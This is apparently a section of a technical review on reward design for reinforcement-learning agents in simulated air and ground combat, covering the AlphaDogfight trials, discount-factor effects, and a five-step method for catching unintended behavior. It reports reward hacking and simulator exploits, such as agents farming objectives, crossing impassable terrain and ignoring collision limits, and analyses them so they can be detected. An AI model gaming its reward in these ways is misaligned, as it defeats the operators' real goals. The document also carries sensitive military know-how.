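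Darcey said that Heron never told the agent to shoot head-on. Heron attributed the behavior to its training method, a league in which many agents fought each other. As the agents all learned the standard maneuvers, they had more trouble getting behind one another, and more fights ended in draws. Some agents found that they could win by shooting during the first approach. Heron kept the agents with the most wins, which were the ones that attacked head-on.

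The league makes it harder to trace the behavior to a single reward. Bell, quoted by Tech Monitor, said the final agent had trained against 102 others with different reward structures, networks and flight patterns. Keeping the agents that won also acted as a second reward, applied to whole agents, and it favored head-on attacks even if the formula for track angle and distance did not.

Darcey said that when an opponent avoided the head-on pass and the two aircraft began to circle, Falco could still get behind and shoot. Falco had to do this against Banger, because the pilot had watched the earlier fights and tried to evade the first attack. In the fifth fight, Banger also flew down toward the 1,000-foot floor, where Heron's earlier agents had often crashed, but Falco stayed above it.

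### Reckless or sensible?

Falco sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision, according to the Center for Public Integrity. Air Force training rules require pilots to stay at least 500 feet apart and forbid gunshots from more than 135 degrees off the target's tail, which rules out a head-on shot. The simulation did not enforce these limits, and DARPA's program manager, Colonel Daniel Javorsek, said that both aircraft in the final match routinely broke them.

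The damage formula makes such near misses almost inevitable. If two F-16s close at a combined 1,200 feet per second, or about 355 knots each, and keep aiming at each other until they are 500 feet apart, they have about 0.4 seconds left before they meet. Even if both turn away at once at 9 g, around the F-16's limit, each moves only about 25 feet to the side, so they pass about 50 feet apart. An agent comes that close because it keeps shooting until the gun stops doing damage at 500 feet, not because it earns anything for being closer.

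The agents' willingness to trade fire at close range can be read as reckless. The published rules ended a fight when an aircraft lost all its health or time ran out, and did not mention collisions or debris. The Center for Public Integrity points out that a pilot who destroys an enemy at very short range may fly into the wreckage and lose an engine. A win with 1 percent of health left also counted as much as an undamaged one, so agents had no reason to avoid a close exchange they expected to win.

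The other reading is that Falco played well under the rules it had. It destroyed other agents' aircraft 213 times and was destroyed 16 times, so it won about 93 percent of the fights that ended in a kill. Losing so rarely weakens the charge that it was reckless. Training limits protect pilots in peacetime, and Aviation Week notes they would not apply in real combat. Banger, who felt uncomfortable taking such shots in person, said an autonomous aircraft fighting alongside a pilot should take them.

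The record of 213 to 16 supports the second reading for the tournament. It is much weaker evidence about a real F-16, because the head-on attack depended on features that the simulation simplified. Falco received its opponent's exact position, did not have to pull a trigger, and faced no risk from wreckage. Its narrow margins against Lockheed Martin's agent suggest that a small loss of accuracy could have reversed many results. Whether the attack is an artifact depends on the aircraft's intended use. It might be a sound tactic for an expendable drone, even with some collisions, but the risks missing from the simulation are too large to ignore when a pilot is on board.

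A designer who wants the agent to respect the 500-foot limit has to penalize violations heavily enough. Suppose a win earns 1 point and a loss −1, and the head-on attack wins 93 percent of the time while maneuvering for position wins 60 percent. The average returns are then 0.86 and 0.20, so a penalty for entering the zone changes the agent's choice only if it is above 0.66. A smaller penalty lowers the score without changing the behavior. Ending the fight as a loss whenever the agent enters the zone is safer, because the agent then gains nothing by shooting first and colliding later.

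The AlphaDogfight trials prepared the way for DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program, which led to live flights with full-size aircraft. *DARPA AlphaDogfight*, an encyclopedia entry, dates tests on the X-62A, a modified F-16, to 2024. A 100-foot pass in a full-size aircraft endangers people and equipment, so either the reward or a separate safety system has to prevent it. Darcey said that Heron would first put Falco in cheap drones with a wingspan of two or three feet, because it expected to crash them.

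Darcey also expected Falco to have trouble flying with a human partner. A human pilot would not make the same head-on passes, and an agent that relied on its partner to make them would respond badly. League training had prepared Falco for many opponents, but not for a teammate who flew like a human pilot.

### An Australian position score

A reward for position can also treat a head-on pass as neutral. Researchers from Federation University, Deakin University and Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group compared reward structures for simulated air combat in 2019. In a follow-up, Kurniawan, Vamplew and colleagues (2020), in *Discrete-to-Deep Supervised Policy Learning*, they trained an agent to pursue another aircraft in two dimensions. Its reward at each step was

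angle score × range score − 0.5

The angle score is 1 when the agent is directly behind its opponent and pointing at it, and 0 when their places are reversed. It averages one angle for aim and one for position, so good aim can make up for a bad position. The range score is highest at 380 meters, about the middle of a fighter's gun range, and falls at shorter and longer distances. At 380 meters, a tail chase earns +0.5, a head-on pass earns 0 and being chased earns −0.5. This reward gives the agent a reason to get out of a head-on pass and behind its opponent, but a weaker reason than Lockheed Martin's control-zone policy had.

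The deduction of 0.5 came from the 2019 study, where it made the agents learn faster. A plausible reason is that it makes poor positions count as failures from the start. Without it, every position would earn at least zero, and an agent whose estimates start at zero would at first treat almost any action as a success.

The deduction cannot change which policy is best in this simulator, because every flight lasts 700 steps and every policy therefore loses the same 350 points before discounting. If an aircraft could crash or be shot down, the deduction could encourage it to end the flight early, as the dense term may have done for Zhu and colleagues' agent.

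The 2020 experiment also shows how much results can vary when the reward stays the same. Kurniawan and colleagues trained each method ten times and tested it against flight paths not used in training. On the hardest path, their own method averaged a position score of 0.40 out of 1, but individual runs ranged from 0.18 to 0.83. Researchers who compared two rewards by training one agent on each could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the reward. The agents never fired a weapon, so a high score shows that an agent learned to follow its target, which Kurniawan and colleagues consider a building block for air combat, but not whether it would win a fight.

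### Position as part of the mission

In pilot training, good positioning can be part of the lesson. In Källström and Heintz's airstrike task, a strike aircraft attacks a defended target while an escort jams the defender's radar. The jamming works best when the escort flies behind the strike aircraft and both line up with the target. The agents lose points when the escort leaves its assigned place, 5 kilometers behind the strike aircraft, and gain up to 0.5 points per step for good alignment. They also lose 1 point for every second of flight.

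After training, an instructor can set the balance between speed and safety with a weight θ between 0.2 and 0.8. The formation penalty is 0.2 points per unit of distance, and the reported totals suggest that the unit is a kilometer. If so, keeping the escort one kilometer closer to its place for one second is worth a delay of 0.8 seconds when θ is 0.2:

(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 1) = 0.8

When θ is 0.8, the penalty for a poor formation equals the penalty for a delay of only 0.05 seconds. The instructor can therefore change the penalty for a poor formation by a factor of 16.

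The agents responded as intended. In one example, agents with the safe setting lined up before entering the range of the air defenses and took 179 seconds, while those with the fast setting entered before they had lined up and took 141. Across 1,000 simulations, the average time score was −396 with the safe setting and −339 with the fast one. No flight could last more than 300 seconds, so these scores must be totals for both aircraft, which means the average flight took about 198 seconds with the safe setting and 170 with the fast one.

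Källström and Heintz also gave the agents a point for every unit of distance they moved closer to the target. Because this bonus is potential-based, it guides an untrained agent toward the target without rewarding detours. The formation and alignment terms change the route by design, because an instructor wants to see an enemy that protects itself with jamming.

### Dense and sparse rewards compared

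Lockheed Martin's tests offer some evidence on whether position terms still help once an agent can fight. The company built 13 versions of its combined agent and flew each one 100 times against each of three opponents. It trained one version's selector only on hitting and being hit. Two later versions used the same three low-level policies but added the terms for track angle and altitude.

| Selector's reward | Wins | Draws | Losses |
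|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting and being hit only | 150 | 91 | 59 |
| With track angle and altitude, 3 days of training | 179 | 61 | 60 |
| With track angle and altitude, 4 days of training | 184 | 58 | 58 |

The added terms hardly changed the number of losses. They appear to have turned about 30 draws into wins, which makes sense if a small reward for pointing at the enemy helps an agent find a shot it would otherwise miss. But other factors may explain the difference, because the later versions also trained from a different mix of starting positions, and a single training run can do well by chance. Even the selector without position terms used low-level policies trained with them, so the test does not show that an agent could learn to dogfight from hits alone.

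Earlier versions of the selector lost points for a large adverse angle, that is, for being anywhere except behind the opponent. The team later replaced this with the track-angle penalty, which penalizes a head-on approach no more than a tail chase. In the first version with the new penalty, the margin of wins over losses rose from 95 to 111. That version also had three low-level policies to choose from instead of two, so the new penalty may not have caused the improvement. The agent the company entered in the final used the track-angle penalty and had a margin of 134, the highest of all 13 agents.

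Newer studies have not settled how to combine position terms with rewards for results. *Tactical intent-driven autonomous air combat behavior generation method* (2025) reports experiments in which sparse and dense rewards conflict. The Lockheed Martin reward has the same kind of conflict at 800 feet, where the agent can raise the simulator's damage score by pressing the attack but gets more shaped reward by breaking off.

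Other researchers have tried to make the weights less rigid. *An air combat maneuver decision-making approach using coupled reward* (Yang, 2025) compared a coupled reward with the usual fixed weights. With the coupled reward, the agent's average reward was 6.3 percent higher in fixed scenarios and 22.8 percent higher in changing ones, though a higher average reward does not necessarily mean more wins. One would expect the larger gain in changing scenarios if the right balance between position and attack depends on the situation.

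Comparisons between studies are harder still, because each team tends to build its own simulator and reward. Greco (2026) addresses this with a common test environment for dogfights, where designers first try out rewards and controls in simple models, then test the agents with realistic flight physics. In a shared simulator, researchers could train agents on Lockheed Martin's reward terms, the Australian score and a plain reward for winning, then compare the agents' wins, losses and near collisions under the same rules.

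## Choosing the discount factor, the opponent and the length of training

Two agents trained on identical reward values can still learn different tactics, because the designer also chooses how heavily to discount delayed rewards, which opponent each agent trains against and when training stops. Reports usually list these choices among the technical settings, so a reader who checks only the reward values can miss them.

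### Three units against two

The clearest example comes from Boron's research at the Naval Postgraduate School, which Boron and Darken described in a 2020 conference paper, *Developing Combat Behavior through Reinforcement Learning in Wargames and Simulations*. Cannon and Goericke, who set out to repeat the work, describe a test in which three Blue units attacked two stationary Red units, one weaker than the other. With a discount factor above 0.98, all three Blue units attacked the stronger Red unit together and then moved on to the weaker one. Below 0.98, two Blue units attacked the stronger Red unit while the third fought the weaker one alone, and the other two joined the third once they had won.

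The two plans correspond to the military principles of mass, which means concentrating combat power at one place and time, and economy of force, which means giving a secondary task the least strength it needs. The split attack uses both, since it still puts two units against the stronger enemy.

Ballard, who adapted Boron's code, gives a damage rule that shows what Blue trades between the plans. Each unit starts with a strength of 150 and at each step inflicts damage equal to a tenth of its current strength. Suppose the weaker Red unit starts at 75, both sides fire continuously, and every fight continues until Red is destroyed. The standard Lanchester equations for attrition then give these results:

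| Plan | Blue strength lost | Steps spent fighting | March between fights |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three attack the stronger unit, then the weaker | 32 | 5.3 | Yes |
| Two attack the stronger unit, one attacks the weaker | 60 | 5.5 | No |

Massing against one Red unit at a time nearly halves Blue's losses compared with splitting to attack both. The fighting takes about as long either way, and the split attack finishes sooner only because Blue doesn't have to march from one Red unit to the other. An agent with a low discount factor accepts the extra losses to save the marching time.

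### What a delay is worth

An invented example shows where the preference changes. A careful attack wins at step 30 and earns 100 points. A hasty one wins at step 20 but loses more units, so it earns 80. If all the points arrive at the end, their discounted values are:

| Discount factor | Careful attack | Hasty attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 74.0 | 65.4 |
| 0.95 | 21.5 | 28.7 |

The two attacks tie when 100γ³⁰ = 80γ²⁰, which means γ¹⁰ = 0.8 and γ ≈ 0.978. In general, the break-even discount factor is

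γ = (points for the fast plan / points for the slow plan)^(1 / steps saved)

The hasty attack would tie with the alternative at a discount factor of 0.956 if it saved only 5 steps, and at 0.989 if it saved 20. Boron's threshold of 0.98 therefore depends on that scenario's distances, losses and rewards. On a larger map with a longer march between the Red units, an agent trained at 0.98 would probably split its force.

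The effect of a discount factor also depends on the length of a step. Lockheed Martin's dogfight agent used a discount factor of 0.99 with 50 steps per second, so a one-second delay reduced a reward's value by 39 percent. In a wargame with one step per turn, the same discount factor reduces it by 1 percent per turn. Readers can't compare the discount factors of two studies without knowing how much simulated time a step covers in each.

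A designer who wants speed can deduct points for time, as Källström and Heintz did in their air missions, instead of relying on the discount factor. The designer then sets explicitly how many minutes are worth one platoon. A discount factor sets this trade only implicitly, and the points lost to delay grow with the reward still to come, so an agent expecting a large victory gives up more points to finish sooner than one expecting a small victory. But a time penalty, like any deduction made at every step, can lead an agent to lose early to stop the deductions.

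Cannon and Goericke could not repeat Boron's comparison in Atlatl, because two infantry units usually destroy an enemy infantry unit before a third can join the attack. Massing three against one therefore wastes a unit, so they tested only whether the agents learned to split their forces. Four of five agents did so from fixed starting positions. The fifth used the same two units for both attacks and left the third idle, earning an average reward of 131.8 out of a possible 175.

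The same split attack can thus come from a low discount factor in one simulator and from the damage rules in another. A researcher who sees an agent divide its force would have to retrain it with a different discount factor to tell whether the original training favored speed over avoiding losses.

### An enemy that moves

Many of the early ground-combat tests gave Blue an enemy that never moved. Cannon and Goericke found out how much their agents depended on a stationary enemy when they tried to train both sides. Their map had two Blue units and one Red unit, a barrier with two passages between them, a city, and rough ground on which infantry took half the usual damage. The first Blue agent trained against a Red unit that stayed in place and fired at any neighboring unit. It learned a sound plan, which was to move a unit onto the rough ground next to Red and attack from cover.

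They then used this Blue agent as the opponent for a Red agent that could move. Blue's reward had not changed, but Red's movements produced positions that Blue had never met in training, and Blue acted at random throughout Red's training. Any Red agent that learned to win this way would have learned to beat an opponent that no longer fought sensibly.

In a second attempt, Cannon and Goericke trained Blue against a Red unit that moved in a random direction 40 percent of the time. This Blue agent responded to Red's position. It headed for the city when Red was near the lower left of the map, and attacked first when Red was in its starting position. At other times it didn't attack.

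Three new Red agents then trained against it for 5 million steps each. One was the Red agent that met Blue at the city and usually won. The other two moved onto rough ground and never attacked.

The reward doesn't explain Red's passivity. In Red's training, the score rose by 2 for each point of strength Blue lost and fell by 1 for each point Red lost, but the training reward again replaced any drop with zero. Red could therefore earn points by attacking and lost none for taking damage, although a destroyed unit could earn nothing more. Waiting in cover earned nothing unless Blue came within range.

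Cannon and Goericke had expected a good Red agent to hold rough ground and destroy the Blue units as they attacked. The two passive agents followed something close to that plan, but the Blue agent they faced often went elsewhere. Since the third Red agent had the same reward and opponent but learned an attack that scored well, chance during training probably decided which plan each agent learned.

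A third Blue agent, trained for 10 million steps from more starting positions, learned to attack from cover when Red stood beside the rough ground, then withdraw the damaged unit and replace it with a fresh one. Two Red agents trained against this Blue agent always moved south, whatever it did. Cannon and Goericke suspected a mistake in their code and had no time to train another, so these two Red agents are not evidence about the effect of the opponent.

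They recommend more varied scripted enemies and a league like the one that trained Heron's dogfight agent. They point to AlphaStar, the StarCraft II program, which learned from 971,000 recorded human games before it competed against other agents. It also kept playing weaker opponents so that it would not forget how to beat them. Military simulations rarely have so many recorded games. A learning opponent can also cause problems for the people running a wargame, and *Scaling Reinforcement Learning Through Feudal Multi-agent Hierarchy* (2022) examines how such an opponent can make the wargame fail.

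### When to stop

Agents need more training to beat harder opponents. When two Blue units attacked one stationary Red unit from fixed positions, three of Cannon and Goericke's five agents found the best attack within a few thousand steps. In another version, Red retreated whenever two Blue units came next to it. Two of five agents learned to pursue it almost perfectly, but only after about 7 million steps. Two others were still attacking in single file at 10 million. Researchers who had stopped at 5 million might have blamed the reward for a failure that more training could fix in some agents.

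Agents sometimes learn faster when the starting positions vary. In the three-against-two battle, four of five agents learned to split their force within 500,000 steps when Blue's starting positions varied. From a fixed start, with the Blue units stacked together, most needed about 2 million steps. Cannon and Goericke suggest that the stacked units had to coordinate their first moves to get out of each other's way.

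An agent can also get worse as training continues. In one test, Blue's two units and the Red unit kept their formation but started at different places on the map. The best agent fought perfectly in all ten test battles after 4.4 million training steps, in six of ten after 4.6 million and in all ten after 5 million. Some of this variation may be luck. An agent that fights perfectly 85 percent of the time would do so in six or fewer of ten battles about once in every 20 checks, and there were 50 checks. Ten battles are too few to choose a stopping point, and a researcher who picks the point with the best result will overestimate the agent.

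### Ballard's test of a changed strategy

Ballard varied the discount factor, the amount of training and the opponent's behavior in one experiment, which had three stages:

1. A mobile Blue team learned to defeat a stationary Red team.
2. Blue's policy stayed fixed while Red learned to defeat it.
3. Blue began to mix random moves into its policy, and the two teams fought 100 battles.

Red's win rate was the share of those battles in which it destroyed every Blue unit. Either 25 or 75 percent of Blue's moves were random. Ballard ran 304 trials with different combinations of settings and fitted a statistical model to the win rates.

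The table gives the model's estimate of how much Red's win rate changes when one setting rises from its lowest to its highest value and the others stay in the middle of their ranges. These estimates are double the published coefficients, which, judging by their size, appear to use a scale from −1 to +1 for each setting. The p-value is the probability of an effect at least this large if the setting made no difference.

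| Setting | Change | Effect on win rate, in percentage points | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue units | 2 to 5 | −64 | below 0.0001 |
| Map width in hexagons | 10 to 15 | −13 | 0.0001 |
| Red units | 2 to 5 | +11 | 0.002 |
| Policy updates in training | 50 to 250 | +2 | 0.63 |
| Random Blue moves | 25% to 75% | −2 | 0.64 |
| Discount factor | 0.965 to 0.995 | −2 | 0.65 |

Red won almost equally often with both discount factors, even though they lie on either side of Boron's threshold. Ballard's conclusion that designers can set the discount factor to any convenient value goes too far if they care about Red's losses or the length of its battles. The study reports neither, and an agent that switched from massing to splitting could win just as often while losing nearly twice as much strength.

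The test also had limited power to find an effect. Red's average win rate was about 63 percent against two Blue units and close to zero against five, so in roughly half the trials the other settings could make little difference to the result. In the model, the higher discount factor appeared to help Red by 6 points when Blue moved mostly at random and hurt it by 9 when Blue mostly kept to its policy. But the model includes 45 effects, and a couple of results this strong (p = 0.036) would be likely to appear by chance.

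Ballard also finds Red fairly resistant to changes in Blue's strategy, which seems to contradict the collapse that Cannon and Goericke saw. The evidence for resistance is weak. In 180 of the 304 trials, Red won none of its 100 battles. Ballard interprets these as trials in which neither side could eliminate the other, but they could include Blue victories, given how the win rate is defined. Ballard also measured Red's win rate only after Blue changed, so we can't tell whether Red lost its advantage or never learned to win. Random moves make Blue less familiar to Red but also a worse fighter, and the two effects may cancel out. Switching Blue to a different but competent policy would be a harder test.

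The choice of learning algorithm had a clearer effect. All three algorithms adjust the policy toward actions that earned more reward, but two of them, TRPO and PPO, limit how much a single update can change it. Red won an average of 41 percent of battles with TRPO, 30 percent with PPO and 22 percent with the simplest method, vanilla policy gradient. Only the difference between TRPO and vanilla policy gradient was statistically significant. Boron, using an earlier version of the same code, had also found signs that TRPO did better when combat damage was not random.

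Ballard's separate models for each algorithm appear to show that longer training helped Red by about 15 percentage points under TRPO and hurt it badly under the other two. But the simple correlations between training length and win rate under those two are almost zero. The PPO model also has an estimate of −0.73 for Blue's random moves, which Ballard treats as a serious weakness of PPO. On the table's scale, this would be a drop of 146 percentage points, which is impossible.

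The likely cause is that the model has too many terms for the data. Ballard ran each combination of settings twice, so the 92 PPO trials cover only 46 combinations, the same as the number of coefficients in the model. The simple correlation between random Blue moves and Red's win rate under PPO is 0.04, which gives no sign of a weakness against random moves. A smaller experiment would give a more reliable answer if it varied only the discount factor, the training length and Blue's policy, with many trials of each combination.

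## Checking a trained agent for unintended behavior

An agent can win most of its battles with tactics that no commander would allow, and a reader can't detect this from its win rate. Two of the six publications in the table of studies, the 2015 experiment by Toubman and colleagues and Ballard's report, judge their agents by win rate alone. Alt's dissertation relies on final game scores, though its purpose was to test the scoring. The other three also describe the agents' tactics or count their losses, so a reader has some chance of noticing unintended behavior.

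A reader with access to the reward function and the simulator can better check for unintended behavior by following five steps. The first two require only the reward function, so a designer can take them before training starts.

### Eight checks from research on self-driving cars

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examines 19 studies that trained driving agents with reinforcement learning, ten of them in detail. It presents eight checks for a reward function. A function that fails any of the first four is flawed, and one that fails any of the last four may be. All eight can be applied to combat agents, some with changes.

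| Check | What the driving studies showed | Use in combat |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reward include hints about how to behave, with no assurance that they are safe? | 13 of 19 included such hints | Applies to most terms for position or distance |
| Does the reward rank outcomes as people would? | 7 of 9 rewards ranked a crash above staying parked | Officers have to supply the ranking |
| How much risk does the reward make worthwhile? | All 9 allowed more crashes than a drunk teenager has | No accident statistics exist for comparison |
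| Has the agent found a loophole? | No blatant cases | Requires replays |
| Does the reward omit an outcome that matters? | Example: passenger comfort | TigerClaw's reward omits Objective Lion |
| Does it count one outcome twice? | Example: collisions and repair costs | A unit in OpSim can lose points for damage and again for destruction |
| Did the designers adjust the reward until the agent behaved well? | 8 of 8 who described their process | Few combat studies describe theirs |
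| Does the paper give the full reward, discount factor, ending rules and step length? | 1 of 10 did | OpSim's published values don't explain its reported reward |

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive method for validating a reward function. It points out that nobody can search for every loophole by hand in a domain as complex as driving, and proposes, as a first step, software that generates critical scenarios. The same limit applies to combat. Cannon and Goericke could calculate the best plan for three units on a small map, but nobody could do that for a brigade.

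### Step 1: Write down the exchange rates and break-even values

The exchange rate shows which trades earn points, and the break-even value shows when the agent should switch from one plan to another. Knox and colleagues add a measure of risk. They compare a safe choice with a gamble that succeeds with probability p, and find the p at which both have the same return:

return of the safe choice = p × return of success + (1 − p) × return of failure

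Suppose a car earns 10 points for completing a drive, loses 100 for crashing and gets nothing for staying parked. If p is the probability of completing a drive, driving and staying parked have the same expected score when 10p = 100(1 − p), so p is about 0.91, or ten completed drives for every crash. If each drive is 10 kilometers long and crashes happen halfway, the car covers 105 kilometers per crash. Any car that crashes less often than this earns more by driving than by staying parked, even though the penalty is ten times the reward.

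Knox and colleagues did this calculation for nine published rewards and compared the results with US accident figures. They estimated that drunk drivers aged 16 and 17 crash 37 times as often as sober ones. Even the most cautious of the nine rewards would favor driving over staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as those drunk teenagers. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real safety standards don't apply.)

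The same calculation reveals a problem in TigerClaw. A platoon that crosses the wadi and is lost earns 0, the same as one that stays put, while one that crosses, destroys a Red platoon and survives earns 20. For a single platoon, the break-even chance of success is therefore zero, so any chance of success makes crossing worthwhile. Discounting makes this worse because the points for crossing arrive before the penalty for being lost. With γ = 0.99 and 20 steps between the two, a platoon certain to be destroyed still earns 1.8 points by crossing. If the designer took back the crossing points when a platoon was lost on the east bank, the break-even chance would rise to one in three before discounting.

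One objection to heavier penalties is that an unskilled agent may learn to do nothing. Park and colleagues, for example, warned about combat agents that avoid fighting. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it as the agent improves. The full penalty should match the risk people would accept in reality.

### Step 2: Rank some outcomes and ask officers to do the same

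People find it hard to say how many points a lost platoon should be worth, but they can often say which of two battles went better. In a driving example from Knox and colleagues, nearly everyone would prefer a car that stays parked to one that drives halfway to its destination and crashes.

In combat, fewer pairs of outcomes are easy to rank, because staying put can be a failure and a heavy loss can be justified. The designer should therefore write down several outcomes, calculate their rewards, and ask several officers to rank the outcomes without seeing the rewards. The outcomes in this table are invented, but their rewards are calculated from TigerClaw's published values, assuming 16 Blue units, no discounting, and that any lost unit had already crossed.

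| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| All units cross, destroy 15 Red units and lose 13 of their own | 180 |
| All units cross, destroy 5 Red units, lose 4 and seize Objective Lion | 170 |
| Eight units cross, destroy 8 Red units and lose none | 160 |
| All units cross and are lost without destroying anything | 0 |
| No unit moves | 0 |

Most officers would probably rank the second outcome first, since the order was to seize Objective Lion and the force can still fight. They probably also wouldn't rate the last two as equal. If the officers agree on a ranking that differs from the one the reward produces, the designer should change the reward. If the officers disagree, the designer has built in a ranking that the command hasn't settled, and someone with authority should decide it.

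It matters who judges the agent's behavior. Scholl, Briggs and colleagues warn in *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, a RAND study of mission planning, that people unfamiliar with an area may not recognize undesirable behavior and so cannot write a suitable reward. A programmer, for example, might see nothing wrong with the first outcome in the table.

### Step 3: Compare the reward with the game score

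After training, the tester should record the agent's training reward and a separate measure of success for the same battles, because either one alone can mislead. In Atlatl's two-against-two battles, the ending with the higher reward had the lower game score. Readers can see this only because Cannon and Goericke reported both.

The driving studies often had the opposite gap, reporting measures such as the number of collisions but not the agents' returns. Of the eight studies with hints in the reward that Knox and colleagues examined in detail, only three reported returns. Without them, a reader couldn't tell whether a car that crashed often had failed to earn its reward or had earned it by driving dangerously.

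The tester should repeat the comparison as training continues. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) found capability thresholds at which agents suddenly changed their behavior and did much worse by the true measure of success. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train the final agent longer than the agents they used to choose the reward. A reward that seemed harmless in short tests may therefore cause trouble in the final run.

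However, a game score can't reveal every artifact. If the simulator lets a tank do something a real tank couldn't, doing it may raise both the reward and the score.

### Step 4: Watch the replays

In early experiments, the Army Research Laboratory found that its agent had learned to send armored units across impassable terrain. Goecks and colleagues attribute this to a flaw in the simulator and cite it to show that such exploits often go unnoticed until someone carefully inspects the trained agent's behavior.

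They don't specify which terrain the armor crossed, but the main obstacle on the TigerClaw map was the wadi, which Narayanan and colleagues describe as impassable except at a few crossing points. A later study of the same scenario, *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control*, counts only two viable ones. These crossings are the main tactical problem in the scenario because Red can concentrate its defense on them. An agent that could cross anywhere would collect its 10 points per unit sooner and probably lose fewer units, so the fault would look like good tactics in a table of rewards and casualties.

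Neither of the laboratory's 2021 accounts describes a repair, and the earlier one, by Narayanan and colleagues, does not mention the exploit. That paper reports the StarCraft II results as total reward and Blue casualties, so a reader can't tell from the numbers whether the tested agent could still use the exploit. Goecks and colleagues conclude from the episode that a learning agent can help engineers find faults in a simulator.

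They also recommend testing the agent regularly during training against a rule-based commander or another trained agent, and call visualization tools essential for finding unintended behavior. But a tester who watches only familiar battles can miss much of this behavior. In one of Cannon and Goericke's experiments, five agents trained with two Blue units and one Red unit in fixed positions. The tester then moved the whole formation to 14 places on the map. All five agents attacked correctly when the formation started in an odd-numbered column, but moved at random for the entire battle when it started in an even-numbered one.

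The reward was the same in every column, so it can't explain the difference. Cannon and Goericke conclude that the agents didn't recognize the new positions. The neural network's design may have contributed, because its first layer scans the map two cells at a time in one direction, and the coordinates of odd and even columns are offset by one cell. Replaying the agents only from the original position would not have revealed the problem, because all five performed perfectly there.

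### Find the cause before choosing a repair

Odd behavior can have three causes, and each needs a different repair:

- **A simulator fault:** The simulator allows something that could not happen in reality.
- **A reward fault:** The odd behavior earns more than the behavior the designer wanted.
- **Incomplete training:** The desired behavior would earn more, but the agent never found it.

The tester should first check whether real vehicles could do what the replay shows. If they could not, engineers need to correct the simulator. Changing the reward would be a poor fix for the problem of armor driving on impassable terrain, because the shortcut would still help the agent under any reward for getting across.

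If the behavior is possible, the tester can write a better plan by hand, run it in the same simulator and compare its return with the agent's. Knox and colleagues recommend making this plan by changing the agent's actions just enough to remove the bad behavior. If the plan's return is lower than the agent's, the reward favors the bad behavior, and if it is higher, the agent missed a better plan.

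In Atlatl's city experiments, unintended behavior came from the reward in one case and from inadequate training in another. When the city was worth 60 points per turn, fighting first would have earned less, so the reward caused the agents to farm the objective. On Map 5, fighting first would have earned more, so the four agents that skipped the fight needed better training, not a lower value for the city.

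The tester has to compare the hand-written plan with the agent's using the training reward and its discount factor, not the game score. The comparison also needs many battles if chance affects the result. If the hand-written plan earns less than the agent's, the tester should try several other hand-written plans before concluding that the reward is at fault, because the first one may be bad.

Some behavior has more than one cause. A real aircraft could have made the head-on attacks seen in the AlphaDogfight Trials, but the simulator did not model wreckage, and Heron Systems kept the agents that won most often. Similarly, an agent can accept reckless losses because the penalty for them is low, because the simulator makes its attack too effective, or both.

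### Step 5: Change one term and retrain

If the reward seems to be the cause, the last step is to change one of its terms, train new agents and check whether the behavior changes where the reward calculations show it should. *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning*, a RAND study of air mission planning by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, found that reward functions can change an agent's behavior drastically and in unexpected ways, so a change that nobody predicted is weak evidence about its cause.

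A tester needs to train several agents at each reward value to tell the effect of the reward from luck. Suppose one agent is trained with Atlatl's city worth 25 points and another with it worth 45, on either side of the break-even value. If one fights and the other goes straight to the city, there is a 1 in 2 chance that they would match the prediction even if the city's value had no effect. With five agents at each value, if all five fight at 25 and all five go straight to the city at 45, that chance falls to 1 in 252.

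The tester also has to keep everything else the same. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, showed how much the other settings matter. Their agent lived on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and at each step it had a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty. They measured success by the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent wasn't hungry. Each reward function consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

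Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 such reward functions and ranked the functions by the agents' success. They then changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked the functions again. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.12 on a scale where 1 means identical order. One reward function produced about 13,000 successful steps over all of training with a discount factor of 0.99, and about 94,000 with 0.8. In a smaller test of 107 reward functions and four learning algorithms, the highest correlation between any two algorithms' rankings was 0.25.

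A combat study that finds one reward better than another has shown this only for the algorithm and settings it used. For example, Toubman and colleagues found an advantage for the kill-probability reward using dynamic scripting, but that advantage might disappear with a neural network.

Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, an hour to design a reward for the same grid. The results were poor for such a simple task:

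- 53 percent submitted a reward that failed to represent the task for at least some placements of the food and water.
- 97 percent added hints, although the agents could learn without them.
- 83 percent judged how good each situation was by itself. Only 30 percent remarked on how rewards would add up over time.

One participant gave the agent 0.3 points for each step it was hungry but not thirsty, reasoning that this was better than being thirsty. The highest-scoring policy was then to stay at the water and drink forever. This is a small example of objective farming, and the participant could have caught it by adding up the points for a whole run, as in step 1.

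Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of 22 participants overfitted their reward, meaning they tuned it too closely to one learning setup. This figure is less convincing than the evidence that people wrote rewards for the wrong task, which came from calculating nearly optimal policies and comparing their results. The researchers counted a reward as overfitted if any other reward the same person had tried did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. Participants tried about four rewards each, so a typical final choice had about nine chances to be counted as overfitted.

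Retraining can introduce errors if the designer keeps changing the reward until the replays look right. Knox and colleagues warn that a reward tuned this way may fail in situations the designer never tested. They accept changing hints that are kept separate from the true reward, and correcting the true reward when the agent's behavior shows that that reward measures the wrong outcome. In a combat study, the designer should also set aside some maps and opponents for a final test.

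### Artifacts reported so far

This table lists the main artifacts from the studies, along with failures that might at first look like artifacts. The causes listed are the most probable ones, but few of the studies tested them directly.

| Behavior | Study or team | Probable cause | How it came to light | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armor crossed impassable terrain | Goecks and colleagues | Simulator | Inspection of the trained agent | No repair reported |
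| Blue sat in a city worth 60 points per turn | Cannon and Goericke | Reward | Comparison of three city values | At 20 points, three of five agents fought first |
| Blue skipped a worthwhile fight on Map 5 | Cannon and Goericke | Incomplete training | Comparison with the calculated best plan | Nothing reported |
| Blue moved at random in even columns | Cannon and Goericke | Training from one position, perhaps network design | Tests from 14 positions | Nothing reported |
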